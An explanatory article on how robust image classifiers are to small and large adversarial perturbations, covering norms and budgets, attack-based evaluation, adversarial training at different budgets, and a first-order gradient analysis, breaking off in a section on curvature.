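# Robustness to small and large adversarial perturbations in image classifiers

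## What counts as a small or a large perturbation?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". In 2013 researchers showed that a slight, deliberately chosen change to a picture can make an otherwise accurate network return the wrong label, even when a person can hardly tell the two pictures apart. A change chosen for this purpose is called an adversarial perturbation. Most work on defenses since then has aimed to keep the label correct under tiny changes, but attackers can also make larger ones. Does protection against small perturbations carry over to large ones? Where it does not, can purification (processing the picture to remove a possible perturbation before the classifier receives it) provide the missing protection? A definite answer to either question requires numerical definitions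 of "small" and "large".

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel or, in a colour picture, of its red, green or blue part. Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. The classifier is a function f that turns a list x of d values into one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. A perturbation δ is another list of d numbers, which the attacker adds to x while keeping every value of x + δ between 0 and 1. The attack succeeds if the highest score in f(x + δ) belongs to any class other than the correct one, y.

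Nearly all of this research uses three datasets of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, so d is 784. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle at 32 by 32 pixels, so d is 3,072. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories, usually fed to networks at 224 by 224 pixels, so d is 150,528.

### Norms and budgets

A norm measures the size of a perturbation by combining the changes to all the image's pixel values into a single number. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any one value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255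 brightness steps, about 3% of the range.

The usual budgets are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the project behind the best-known leaderboard of robust classifiers, took its budgets from earlier papers, which had picked values small enough that the true label should stay the same. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) still uses those values as reference points and adds an L2 budget for ImageNet. The MNIST budget is the one used to train and test the network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017).

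| Dataset | Values per picture | Usual L∞ budget | Longest L2 change it allows | Usual L2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | none settled |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 (0.031) | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 (0.016) | 6.09 | 3.0 |

A perturbation within an L∞ budget of ε reaches its greatest L2 length, ε√d, when it changes every value by the full ε. For CIFAR-10, that length is 1.74 at 8/255 and 3.48 at 16/255. The L∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows changes more than three times as long as the L2 budget does. But only the L2 budget allows a single value to change by half its range. A robustness figure means little without its norm. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under L∞ ranked in the bottom half under every other norm they tried.

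*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the distance between two random points in the cube of all possible CIFAR-10 pictures as a yardstick for perturbation length. The expected squared difference in each value is 1/6, so the expected squared distance is 3,072/6 = 512, and the points lie about 22.6 apart. The longest perturbation at 8/255 has length 1.74, roughly 8% of that distance, and the longest at 16/255 covers roughly 15%. These percentages are the same for any dataset, since both lengths grow with √d. Random points in the cube look like coloured static, though, so the yardstick reflects the size of the cube and is a poor guide to the distance between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog.

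The length of a perturbation also understates how much a larger budget helps the attacker. Doubling ε doubles how far the attacker can move the image, but it multiplies the volume of the permitted region by 2 for each of the 3,072 values (ignoring the cut-off at 0 and 1), a factor with more than 900 digits. A classifier robust at 16/255 has to classify every image in that added volume correctly.

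In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call attacks bounded by a norm, such as L2, a highly limited model of real threats. They defend the model because it is exact enough to test, and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. However, a classifier that withstands norm-bounded attacks may still fail under realistic ones.

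### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within ε. Nobody can try every perturbation, and Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which makes it infeasible in practice for a large one. Researchers instead attack the classifier and count the pictures it still gets right.

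The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point within the budget and repeatedly nudges every value in the direction that raises the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. After each nudge, it moves the image back inside the budget if necessary. Each step is x ← Π(x + α·sign(∇L)), where x is the current image, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to x, α is the step size and Π is the move back inside the budget.

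If PGD succeeds, the picture is certainly vulnerable. If it fails, a better attack might still have succeeded, so the measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true one. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained scored 56.1% at 8/255 against a one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. The network was the same each time. (Lower bounds exist as well: they come from mathematical certificates, and often fall far below the truth.)

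The gap between measured and true accuracy has repeatedly misled researchers. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, count hundreds of proposed defences, of which only a handful proved robust. PGD can fail, for example, when a network's scores are too large. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant leaves every label the same, but makes the usual loss so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero, which gives PGD no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem and got a much better estimate of its true accuracy by dividing its scores by a constant.

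Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the pictures the earlier ones failed on. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses, the third looks for the smallest change that works, and the fourth searches at random without gradients. When Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but two, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 of them. AutoAttack has been the usual minimum test since, but some defences also need an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the particular defence. Croce and colleagues therefore keep randomised classifiers, and those that run an optimisation for each picture, off their leaderboard. This matters for purification, which often involves randomness.

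The same search serves for defence. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for network weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over training pictures (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget, and PGD approximates it. The outer minimum is ordinary training, but at each step the network learns from newly perturbed pictures instead of the originals. The budget ε is part of the objective, so whoever trains the network has to choose it in advance, and the formula doesn't cover larger perturbations. In 2017 the method gave 45.8% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 89.3% on MNIST at 0.3. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested in 2026, the best reached about 68% at 8/255, so it still misclassified nearly a third of the pictures under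 a change that people hardly notice.

### What a person sees

Perturbations fall into three bands according to their effect on a person's judgement, which the numbers so far don't measure. They can be hardly visible, visible but label-preserving, or label-changing. After a label-changing perturbation, a person would give the picture a different label, so a classifier that keeps the original one is making a mistake.

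*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes three bands of perturbation size on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the perturbed image looks like the original. At 16/255, some perturbed images look unchanged or differ only in ways that do not affect the label, while others begin to resemble another class. At 32/255, the changes are obvious and often flip the label a person would give. In what follows, "small" means within the standard benchmark budget and "large" means beyond it, so large perturbations include both the 16/255 and 32/255 bands, and some at 16/255 are still hard to notice.

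Whether a perturbation counts as small or large depends on the image. A small budget is enough to erase an object that differs from its background by only a few brightness steps. MNIST digits have very high contrast, with nearly white strokes on black, which explains why the usual budget for MNIST is almost ten times that for CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues observe that people can often still read a digit under L∞ noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

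What counts as small or large also depends on the norm. An L∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST allows an L2 length of up to 8.4, and the digit often remains recognizable. But Mądry and colleagues thought that MNIST perturbations with an L2 length of only 4.5 could confuse even a person. An L2 attacker can use the whole budget on a few strokes, which an L∞ attacker cannot do.

Fixing both the norm and the length of a perturbation does not determine whether it changes an image's true label. An L∞ budget of 32/255, for example, allows every value in a mid-toned CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog to be brightened by 32/255. No perturbation within that budget is longer in either L∞ or L2, yet the image still obviously shows the same frog. Addepalli and colleagues dismiss robustness at 32/255 as having no practical relevance because so many attacks of that size change the true label. That seems too hasty, since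 many other changes of the same size leave it intact.

A perturbation that people can hardly see can still be easy for software to detect. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detection algorithms identify AutoAttack's perturbations at 8/255 almost perfectly, and argues that the standard budget is therefore unrealistically large. This is a fair argument about attacks that must evade a detector, but detectability doesn't protect a classifier that runs without one.

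### Robust accuracy as a curve

No single ε separates the perturbations that matter from those that don't, so it is natural to report robust accuracy as a function of ε. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) recommends such curves because they are more informative than accuracy at a single ε. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) reports that one CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained at 8/255, had an accuracy of 87% with no attack, 53% at 8/255, 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255.

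The true curve of accuracy against ε can never rise, because every perturbation within a budget of 8/255 is also within a budget of 16/255. At each ε, the curve gives the share of pictures for which the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier is larger than ε.

Accuracy under attack also has to fall as the perturbation budget grows, however good the classifier. If two pictures of different classes are close enough that an attacker can turn both into the same third picture, the classifier's label for that picture will be wrong for at least one of them. Shaeiri and colleagues derive an exact formula for a case in which two equally common classes each form a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ, and the centres of the clouds are a distance D apart. The best possible robust classifier puts its boundary halfway between the centres, and its accuracy under an L2 budget ε is Φ((D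 − 2ε)/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If D is 4σ, the accuracy is 97.7% with no attack and 84.1% at ε = σ. At ε = 2σ, half the distance between the centres, it falls to 50%, which is no better than chance.

For real pictures nobody knows the optimal curve, but there is a point by which it must have collapsed. At an L∞ budget of 0.5 the attacker can move every value to exactly 0.5, which turns any picture whatever into the same flat grey. The classifier has one label for flat grey. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, that label is right for 10% of the pictures, so no classifier can beat chance at 0.5 or above. (It can do worse, as the 1% above shows, because an attacker looks for wrong answers and a random guesser does not.)

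This lets readers check published results without access to the model. Mądry and colleagues applied the check to an earlier paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which had reported an impossible 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 because it had tested only with a one-step attack. Based on the same idea, Carlini and colleagues recommend routinely plotting accuracy against the budget, extending the plot until the attack succeeds on every picture, and distrusting the attack if its success rate ever drops as the budget grows.

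Shaeiri and colleagues trained a network on MNIST at ε = 0.5 that kept 80% accuracy under the PGD settings used in training. That is too high, because a perturbation of this size can turn every image the same grey, which limits any classifier to about 11% (the share of the most common digit). They suspected that the attack was too weak. Accuracy fell to 30% when they used 1,000 smaller steps, and to between 14% and 20% when they used 2,000 steps that followed the gradient itself instead of only its sign, which is still above the limit. The network had adapted to the weak attack used in training and had not become robust. Their network for ε = 0.4, by contrast, kept about 90% accuracy under all the PGD settings they tried.

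Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a curve can fall smoothly to zero and still be too high along the way. If researchers run a separate attack at each budget, a rise in the curve reveals a failed attack. If they search for the smallest successful perturbation of each image and count how many exceed each budget, as Scionis and colleagues do, the curve cannot rise, so they can check only where it reaches zero. With this second method, though, more computation can only lower the curve. A defence that looks worse than a rival after a brief attack will therefore not score any higher after a longer one.

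The ranking of two models can change with the perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 model trained against L∞ perturbations with another trained against three norms at once. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, the first leads by 70% to 59%, but at larger budgets the second overtakes it. Under L∞, they found only one pair that switches order beyond the standard budget, on ImageNet, so a model that leads at the usual ε often leads at larger ones too. A leaderboard with a single ε cannot show which pairs switch order.

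## Does training at one perturbation size protect at another?

Adversarial training uses a perturbation size chosen in advance, but an attacker may use a different one. Training gives some protection against larger perturbations, but that protection drops quickly as their size increases. Shaeiri and colleagues saw this drop in a CIFAR-10 network they tested.

In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) trained thirteen copies of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. One copy had ordinary training, and the other twelve had adversarial training, one at each budget from 1/255 to 12/255 in steps of 1/255. They then attacked every copy with 20-step PGD at a range of budgets. The table shows the percentage accuracy of five copies.

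| Training budget | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.6 | 18.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2/255 | 88.8 | 77.9 | 56.4 | 19.4 | 4.3 |
| 4/255 | 88.1 | 79.1 | 65.5 | 36.2 | 15.5 |
| 8/255 | 84.6 | 76.7 | 68.5 | 48.8 | 31.2 |
| 12/255 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 65.2 | 52.5 | 39.3 |

Ordinary training gives almost no accuracy against 4/255 attacks, so even training at 2/255 helps greatly against them. This protection weakens at larger perturbation sizes. When the attack grows from the training size to twice that size, accuracy drops from 78% to 56% for the network trained at 2/255, from 65% to 36% for the one trained at 4/255, and from 56% to 24% for the one trained at 6/255.

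On MNIST the drop is much more abrupt. Shaeiri and colleagues report that a network trained at ε = 0.3 had 91% accuracy at 0.3 and only 15% at 0.4. This collapse is avoidable, because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. Shaeiri and colleagues analysed an idealised version with two classes, in which every pixel takes one of two values and each class has a typical pattern with random deviations. The best robust classifier rounds each pixel to the nearer value and compares the result with the two patterns. An L∞ perturbation smaller than half the gap between the values cannot change any rounded pixel, so the classifier loses no accuracy until ε reaches 0.5, where it drops to chance. Real digits have grey edges, so the result holds only roughly for them, but a classifier should still be able to handle 0.4 nearly as well as 0.3. The network trained at 0.3 had not learned to do so.

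*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) runs the same test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with networks trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. It concludes that robustness does not transfer across budgets. That is too strong for CIFAR-10, where adversarial training gives 36% accuracy at twice the training budget, compared with zero for ordinary training.

### Training at the larger budget

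Early attempts to fix this by training at the larger budget from the start often failed. Shaeiri and colleagues found that on MNIST the training loss hardly fell for budgets above about 0.35, and they saw the same problem at large budgets on CIFAR-10. Changing the network design, optimiser, learning rate, weight initialisation scheme or PGD settings made little difference. The loss was high even on the training images, so the problem wasn't a failure to generalise.

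Training at these budgets may have failed because no good solution existed, or because training could not find one. To find out which, Shaeiri and colleagues took a network already trained at a smaller budget and continued training it at the larger one, a procedure usually known as a warm start. After five more passes through the MNIST training set at 0.4, a network first trained at 0.3 had an accuracy of 98% with no attack, 94% at 0.3 and 90% at 0.4. Before those passes, its accuracy at 0.4 was 15%. So a good solution existed, and training from random weights had not found it. Starting from the weights of an ordinarily trained network did not help.

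The warm-started MNIST network also did better against L2 perturbations, which its training had not covered. At length 5, its accuracy was about 60%, compared with 30% for the network trained at 0.3.

The CIFAR-10 results were more modest:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
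| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Raising the training perturbation size from 8/255 to 16/255 increased accuracy at 16/255 by 14 points and reduced accuracy on clean (unperturbed) pictures by 12 points. Raising it to 32/255 also lowered the training loss, but the resulting classifier is hardly usable. It gets two thirds of clean pictures wrong, and its 16% accuracy at 32/255 is only six points above chance. It is unclear from this experiment whether a better method could do much better at 32/255, because many perturbations of that size change what a person sees. The experiment measured accuracy under attack using PGD with 200 steps, without the other attacks in AutoAttack, so those figures may be somewhat too high.

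To see why the starting point matters, Shaeiri and colleagues measured the loss at 200 points along the straight line between a network's starting weights θ₀ and its final weights θ₁:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, with α running from 0 to 1.

For a random start and a small ε, the loss along this line was convex, or bowl-shaped, which suits gradient descent. The curve stopped being convex as ε grew, but with a warm start it was close to convex even at the larger ε. The loss measured at the old, smaller ε also stayed low all along the line, which suggests that training searched only among weights already robust at that ε. That would explain why five passes were enough. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because a single line covers very little of a space with millions of dimensions.

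In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) found that standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 basically failed above a budget of about 0.06, or 15/255. They blamed the training attack. Early in training, the boundary between two classes is still crude, and a full-strength attack can push pictures of one class far into the territory of the other. In the seventh-layer output of a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, clean pictures formed a separate cluster for each class, but pictures perturbed by 20-step PGD were thoroughly mixed. The researchers called this "cross-over mixture". The network then has to give different labels to pictures that it represents in nearly the same way.

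One remedy was to stop PGD zero to three steps after it first fools the network. The training images then lie just across the decision boundary, and the attack automatically gets harder as the network improves. With three extra steps, robust accuracy held for perturbation budgets up to about 0.09.

Using strong attacks early in training can reduce the final network's robustness, even at the standard budget. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, trained a network at 8/255 for 120 passes through CIFAR-10. When they replaced PGD with a weak one-step attack for the first 20 passes, the final network was more robust. They then built a schedule that strengthens the attack gradually, based on how far each attack is from a local maximum of the loss. The allowed distance is large at first and falls to zero near the end of training.

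Warm starts, early stopping and schedules all make training harder gradually. Shaeiri and colleagues also tried raising ε by 0.01 per pass on MNIST. This worked as well as the warm start, with 91% accuracy at 0.4, but every schedule they tried on CIFAR-10 gave poor robustness or overfitted. Addepalli and colleagues later got a gradual increase to work on CIFAR-10. Compared with training at 16/255 throughout, raising ε from 4/255 to 16/255 increased accuracy from 71.6% to 77.2% on clean images and from 47.6% to 50.5% at 8/255, but reduced it from 25.9% to 24.9% at 16/255.

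The idea is still in use. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) proposes a schedule for ε when adversarial training starts from a network pretrained without attacks. That starting point had not worked for Shaeiri and colleagues.

### What training at 16/255 costs

If a network resists every perturbation up to 16/255 on an image, it necessarily resists smaller ones too. But training at 16/255 achieves this for only a minority of images, and the network can lose accuracy on the others at every perturbation size.

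Addepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at both budgets with several methods. Standard adversarial training uses PGD as Mądry and colleagues described it. TRADES, a widely used variant, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the clean picture when the network's outputs for the clean and perturbed pictures differ. They also ran TRADES with AWP, which perturbs the network's weights during training too, and tested the warm start and the early-stopped attacks of Zhang and colleagues. The accuracies below are against AutoAttack at 8/255 and against GAMA, another strong gradient-based attack, at 16/255.

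| Method | Training budget | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (PGD) | 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| Standard (PGD) | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.9% | 19.7% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.6% | 15.9% |
| Early-stopped attacks | 8/255 | 84.4% | 48.1% | 15.2% |
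| Early-stopped attacks | 16/255 | 75.3% | 47.3% | 22.9% |
| Warm start (PGD) | 16/255 | 72.0% | 48.8% | 23.0% |

With standard training, the larger budget raises accuracy by 11 points at 16/255 but lowers it by about two points at 8/255 and by 16 points on clean images. If attackers perturb some share of the images at 16/255 and leave the rest alone, the network trained at 16/255 has the higher overall accuracy only when that share exceeds about 60%. Few applications are attacked that often, but a system may still need the protection because the rare attack is the case that matters.

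Standard training from random weights did not fail at 16/255 here. It scored 26.7% at that size, against 23.0% for the warm start, although the warm start did better on clean images and at 8/255. Shaeiri and colleagues used a larger network, ResNet-50, and other settings, which may explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, 16/255 seems to lie near the point where training from scratch becomes unreliable and the outcome depends on details of the set-up. The warm start is therefore useful at this size but not necessary.

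Training TRADES and AWP at 16/255 made them worse at 16/255 as well. The attack used during training may be part of the reason. TRADES looks for the perturbation that changes the network's output most, and Addepalli and colleagues found this a weaker attack than maximising the ordinary loss. The run with a budget fixed at 16/255 that reached 25.9% at that size also used AWP and TRADES, but its training attack maximised the ordinary loss. AWP in its usual form had the same accuracy on clean pictures but only 15.9% at 16/255. The two runs differ in other ways too, so the attack may not explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison shows that the poor TRADES figures come from one recipe rather than a general limit on training at 16/255.

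Addepalli and colleagues considered 65% accuracy on clean images too low for practical use, so they also tuned the earlier methods to keep clean accuracy at about 80% or higher. None of the tuned methods exceeded about 20% accuracy at 16/255, whatever perturbation size was used in training. Their own method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, which relaxes the requirement that the label stay the same under large perturbations, reached 22.7%.

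The loss of accuracy on clean images also occurs at smaller perturbation budgets and with other kinds of images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) compares networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255 on several biomedical image datasets. The networks trained at 8/255 had slightly but consistently lower test accuracy.

### Training slightly above the expected attack

Sridhar and colleagues found that ResNet-18 networks did best when trained on perturbations larger than the attack, but no more than twice as large. The best network against an attack of 1/255 was trained at 2/255; against 2/255, at 4/255; against 3/255, at 5/255; and against 4/255, at 8/255. They recommend "overdesigning", which means raising the training perturbation size above that of the expected attack until the error on held-out images begins to increase. Raising it too far makes the network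 less robust. Against an attack of 2/255, the network trained at 12/255 was 8 points worse than the one trained at 4/255.

They found this surprising, but it has a plausible explanation. Networks are usually less robust on new pictures than on the ones they trained on, so a network trained to resist perturbations of 4/255 will often fail to resist perturbations that large on a new picture. Training against larger perturbations makes up some of the difference.

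The exact best training budget is uncertain. Against an attack of 6/255, the networks trained at budgets from 8/255 to 12/255 all scored between 58.6% and 59.1%. Sridhar and colleagues name 11/255 as the best in one place and 9/255 in another, but 10/255 scored marginally higher in their table. Against attacks of 8/255 or larger, the best ResNet-18 was trained at 12/255, the largest budget they tried, so the true optimum could be higher.

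The gain from training at a larger perturbation size may also depend on the attack used for testing. In one set of PGD tests, training at 12/255 instead of 8/255 raised accuracy at 8/255 from 48.8% to 52.5%. Addepalli and colleagues ran the stronger AutoAttack on networks with standard training and found almost no gain at 8/255. Accuracy was 48.6% for networks trained at 8/255, 48.7% at 10/255 and 46.2% at 16/255. When tested at 16/255, the network trained at 10/255 scored 18.2%, against 15.8% for the one trained at 8/255, and it lost under two points of accuracy on clean images. These figures suggest that training at slightly above the expected attack size helps against somewhat larger attacks but does little against attacks of the expected size.

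Training against larger attacks can even reduce accuracy when large changes to the picture are accidental. Sridhar and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test pictures with noise, weather effects and other common corruptions. These corruptions are numerically larger than the adversarial perturbations but aren't designed to mislead the network. Average accuracy was 82.0% for the network trained at 2/255, 75.5% for 8/255 and 69.4% for 12/255. The ordinary network scored 66.0%, but it is a weak baseline because it also got fewer clean pictures right than several of the adversarially trained networks, so the decline from 2/255 to 12/255 is the firmer result.

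### One score for many sizes

If every training budget is better at some sizes and worse at others, choosing between networks requires a way to weigh the sizes against each other. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, proposed one. Their starting point is that a classifier is useless below some minimum accuracy τ, which depends on the application. A machine that sorts post, for example, may save money only if it misreads fewer than 5% of addresses. Let a(δ) be the accuracy under attacks of size δ, and let D be the size at which accuracy first drops below τ. The score is the area under the curve up to that point:

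EVP(τ) = ∫₀ᴰ a(δ) dδ.

Accuracy beyond D does not count, however slowly it declines. For users without their own threshold, McCoppin and colleagues suggest a default based on the number of classes, which is 25% for ten classes.

The two CIFAR-10 networks of Shaeiri and colleagues show how the choice of τ works. One trained at 8/255 only, and the other continued at 16/255. Joining their published accuracies with straight lines, and measuring size in steps of 1/255, gives these scores:

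| Minimum accuracy τ | 8/255 only | 8/255, then 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 25% | 8.1 | 10.2 |

The first network is better for a user who needs 60% accuracy, and the second is better for one who can accept 50%. McCoppin and colleagues found the same pattern with L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network scored best for accuracy thresholds above about 95%, and a network trained at an L2 budget of 0.25 scored best between 85% and 95%. As the threshold fell further, networks trained at successively larger budgets scored best.

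The measure shows the trade-off explicitly, which robust accuracy at a single perturbation size does not. Its weakness is that it integrates over δ with equal weight, which treats all sizes as equally likely. That is reasonable for noise or bad weather, but an attacker chooses the size and will normally use the largest one that escapes notice. Against such an attacker, accuracy at that size matters more than any average.

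### Do rankings at 8/255 hold at larger sizes?

Most of these comparisons involve small networks from 2022 or earlier. Direct tests of the leading CIFAR-10 models with strong attacks at 16/255, twice the standard budget, seem to be scarce. *RobustBench* ranks its L∞ models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 only. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) notes that many papers test at one fixed budget, typically 8/255, and adds only smaller ones. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) compares training methods over a range of budgets, but with 20-step PGD. *RobustBlack* (2024) goes up to 16/255 with black-box attacks, which have no access to the network's gradients and so may miss perturbations that a stronger attack would find.

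The older figures from Addepalli and colleagues allow a comparison at exactly 16/255. Five of the methods they trained at 8/255 rank in the same order when tested at 8/255 and 16/255, except that the bottom two swap places. The order changes more when the methods are trained at different perturbation sizes. Standard training at 16/255 ranks below all five when tested at 8/255 but above all five when tested at 16/255.

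The best evidence on more recent models comes from Scionis and colleagues, whose 2026 tests cover whole curves. To rank models without choosing an ε, they build an ideal curve using the most robust model in their collection for each picture. A model's score is the area under its curve as a percentage of the area under the ideal one. Unlike Expected Viable Performance, this score has no minimum accuracy, so robustness still counts at perturbation sizes where most answers are already wrong.

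Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, the ranking by this score is close to the ranking at 8/255. Of the 20 models, 13 keep their place and none moves by more than two, but the top model changes. At 8/255, two models lead with about 68%, and a model by Gowal and colleagues is third with 66.7%. Over the whole curve, Gowal's model is first, with a score of 87.7 against 83.8 and 83.7. The difference at 8/255 is small enough to be chance, since each test used 1,000 pictures, but the lead over the whole curve is harder to attribute to chance. That lead very probably arises beyond 8/255, because otherwise the model would need a large advantage at smaller budgets that vanished completely by 8/255.

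Lower in the ranking, two models both have about 51% robust accuracy at 8/255, but their scores over the whole curve are 69.3 and 62.5. The first model is by Addepalli and colleagues, and the second comes from the same software library as the network that Shaeiri and colleagues used as their baseline.

These scores mix sizes below and above 8/255, so they can't replace a test at 16/255. They suggest that accuracy at 8/255 separates strong models from weak ones quite reliably at larger sizes too, but poorly predicts how models with similar scores rank.

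On ImageNet, a wide lead at the standard budget can disappear at larger ones. At 4/255, a model by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ranks narrowly first of ten, with 54.1%, almost nine points ahead of one by Chen and colleagues. These two are the ImageNet pair whose order reverses at larger budgets. Over the whole curve, the Rodríguez-Muñoz model ranks fourth, with a score of 75.0 against 83.9 for the best.

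## Why does low sensitivity help less as perturbations grow?

Adversarial training with small perturbations mostly lowers a network's sensitivity, which is how fast its scores change as the image changes. This protects well against small perturbations. But larger perturbations can move the image into regions where the scores change faster than they did at the original image, so the sensitivity at the original image poorly predicts how much the scores will change.

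### The first-order argument

An attack succeeds when it pushes the margin m below zero. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Its gradient ∇m is a list with one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the margin rises as that value rises. For a small enough perturbation δ,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x)·δ,

where the last term multiplies each pixel change by its gradient entry and adds up the results. Under an L∞ budget ε, the attacker does most damage by moving every value by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. The damage is then ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is the L1 norm of the gradient:

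lowest margin ≈ m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁.

L1 is the dual norm of L∞. The L2 norm is its own dual, so the same formula holds for an L2 budget with the L2 norm of the gradient. In either case, the label should flip at about ε = m/‖∇m‖.

If a CIFAR-10 image had a margin of 4 and a gradient with an L1 norm of 200, the predicted flip would be at ε = 4/200 = 0.020, or 5.1/255. The average gradient entry would have a magnitude of only 0.065, so changing one value by 0.020 would lower the margin by about 0.0013, but 3,072 such changes would lower it by 4. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the gradient entries were equally large, the noise would typically move the margin by only 0.07.

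The same argument applies to the loss L, which an attack raises by about ε‖∇L‖₁. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the attack, so at small ε it approximately minimises L + ε‖∇L‖₁, the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* for a variant that weights clean and perturbed images equally, which halves the penalty. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that training with PGD is equivalent to penalising an operator norm, the largest factor by which a linear map can stretch its input.

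Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested the argument on small CIFAR-10 networks. They trained some with gradient penalties and others with one-step attacks or PGD. All these methods gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, and a network's average gradient norm almost determined how vulnerable it was. However, their attack changed each value by at most 0.5% of its range, about 1.3/255, which is a sixth of the standard budget. The first-order argument predicts agreement for perturbations this small, and the results don't show whether it continues for larger ones. They also found that during training the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on test images, so a penalty on the training set only partly controls the gradients on other images.

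### What curvature does to the estimate

The first-order estimate assumes that the slope stays the same between the original and perturbed pictures. If the slope in the invented example instead gets steeper along the attack, lowering the margin by a further 2,500ε², the lowest margin is 4 − 200ε − 2,500ε², and the label flips where this reaches zero. The table shows what happens if training lowers the slope at the original picture but leaves the curvature unchanged.

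| Slope at the picture (L1 norm) | Flip if the slope stayed constant | Flip with curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.020 (5.1/255) | 0.0166 (4.2/255) |
| 100 | 0.040 (10.2/255) | 0.0247 (6.3/255) |
| 50 | 0.080 (20.4/255) | 0.0312 (8.0/255) |
| 0 | never | 0.040 (10.2/255) |

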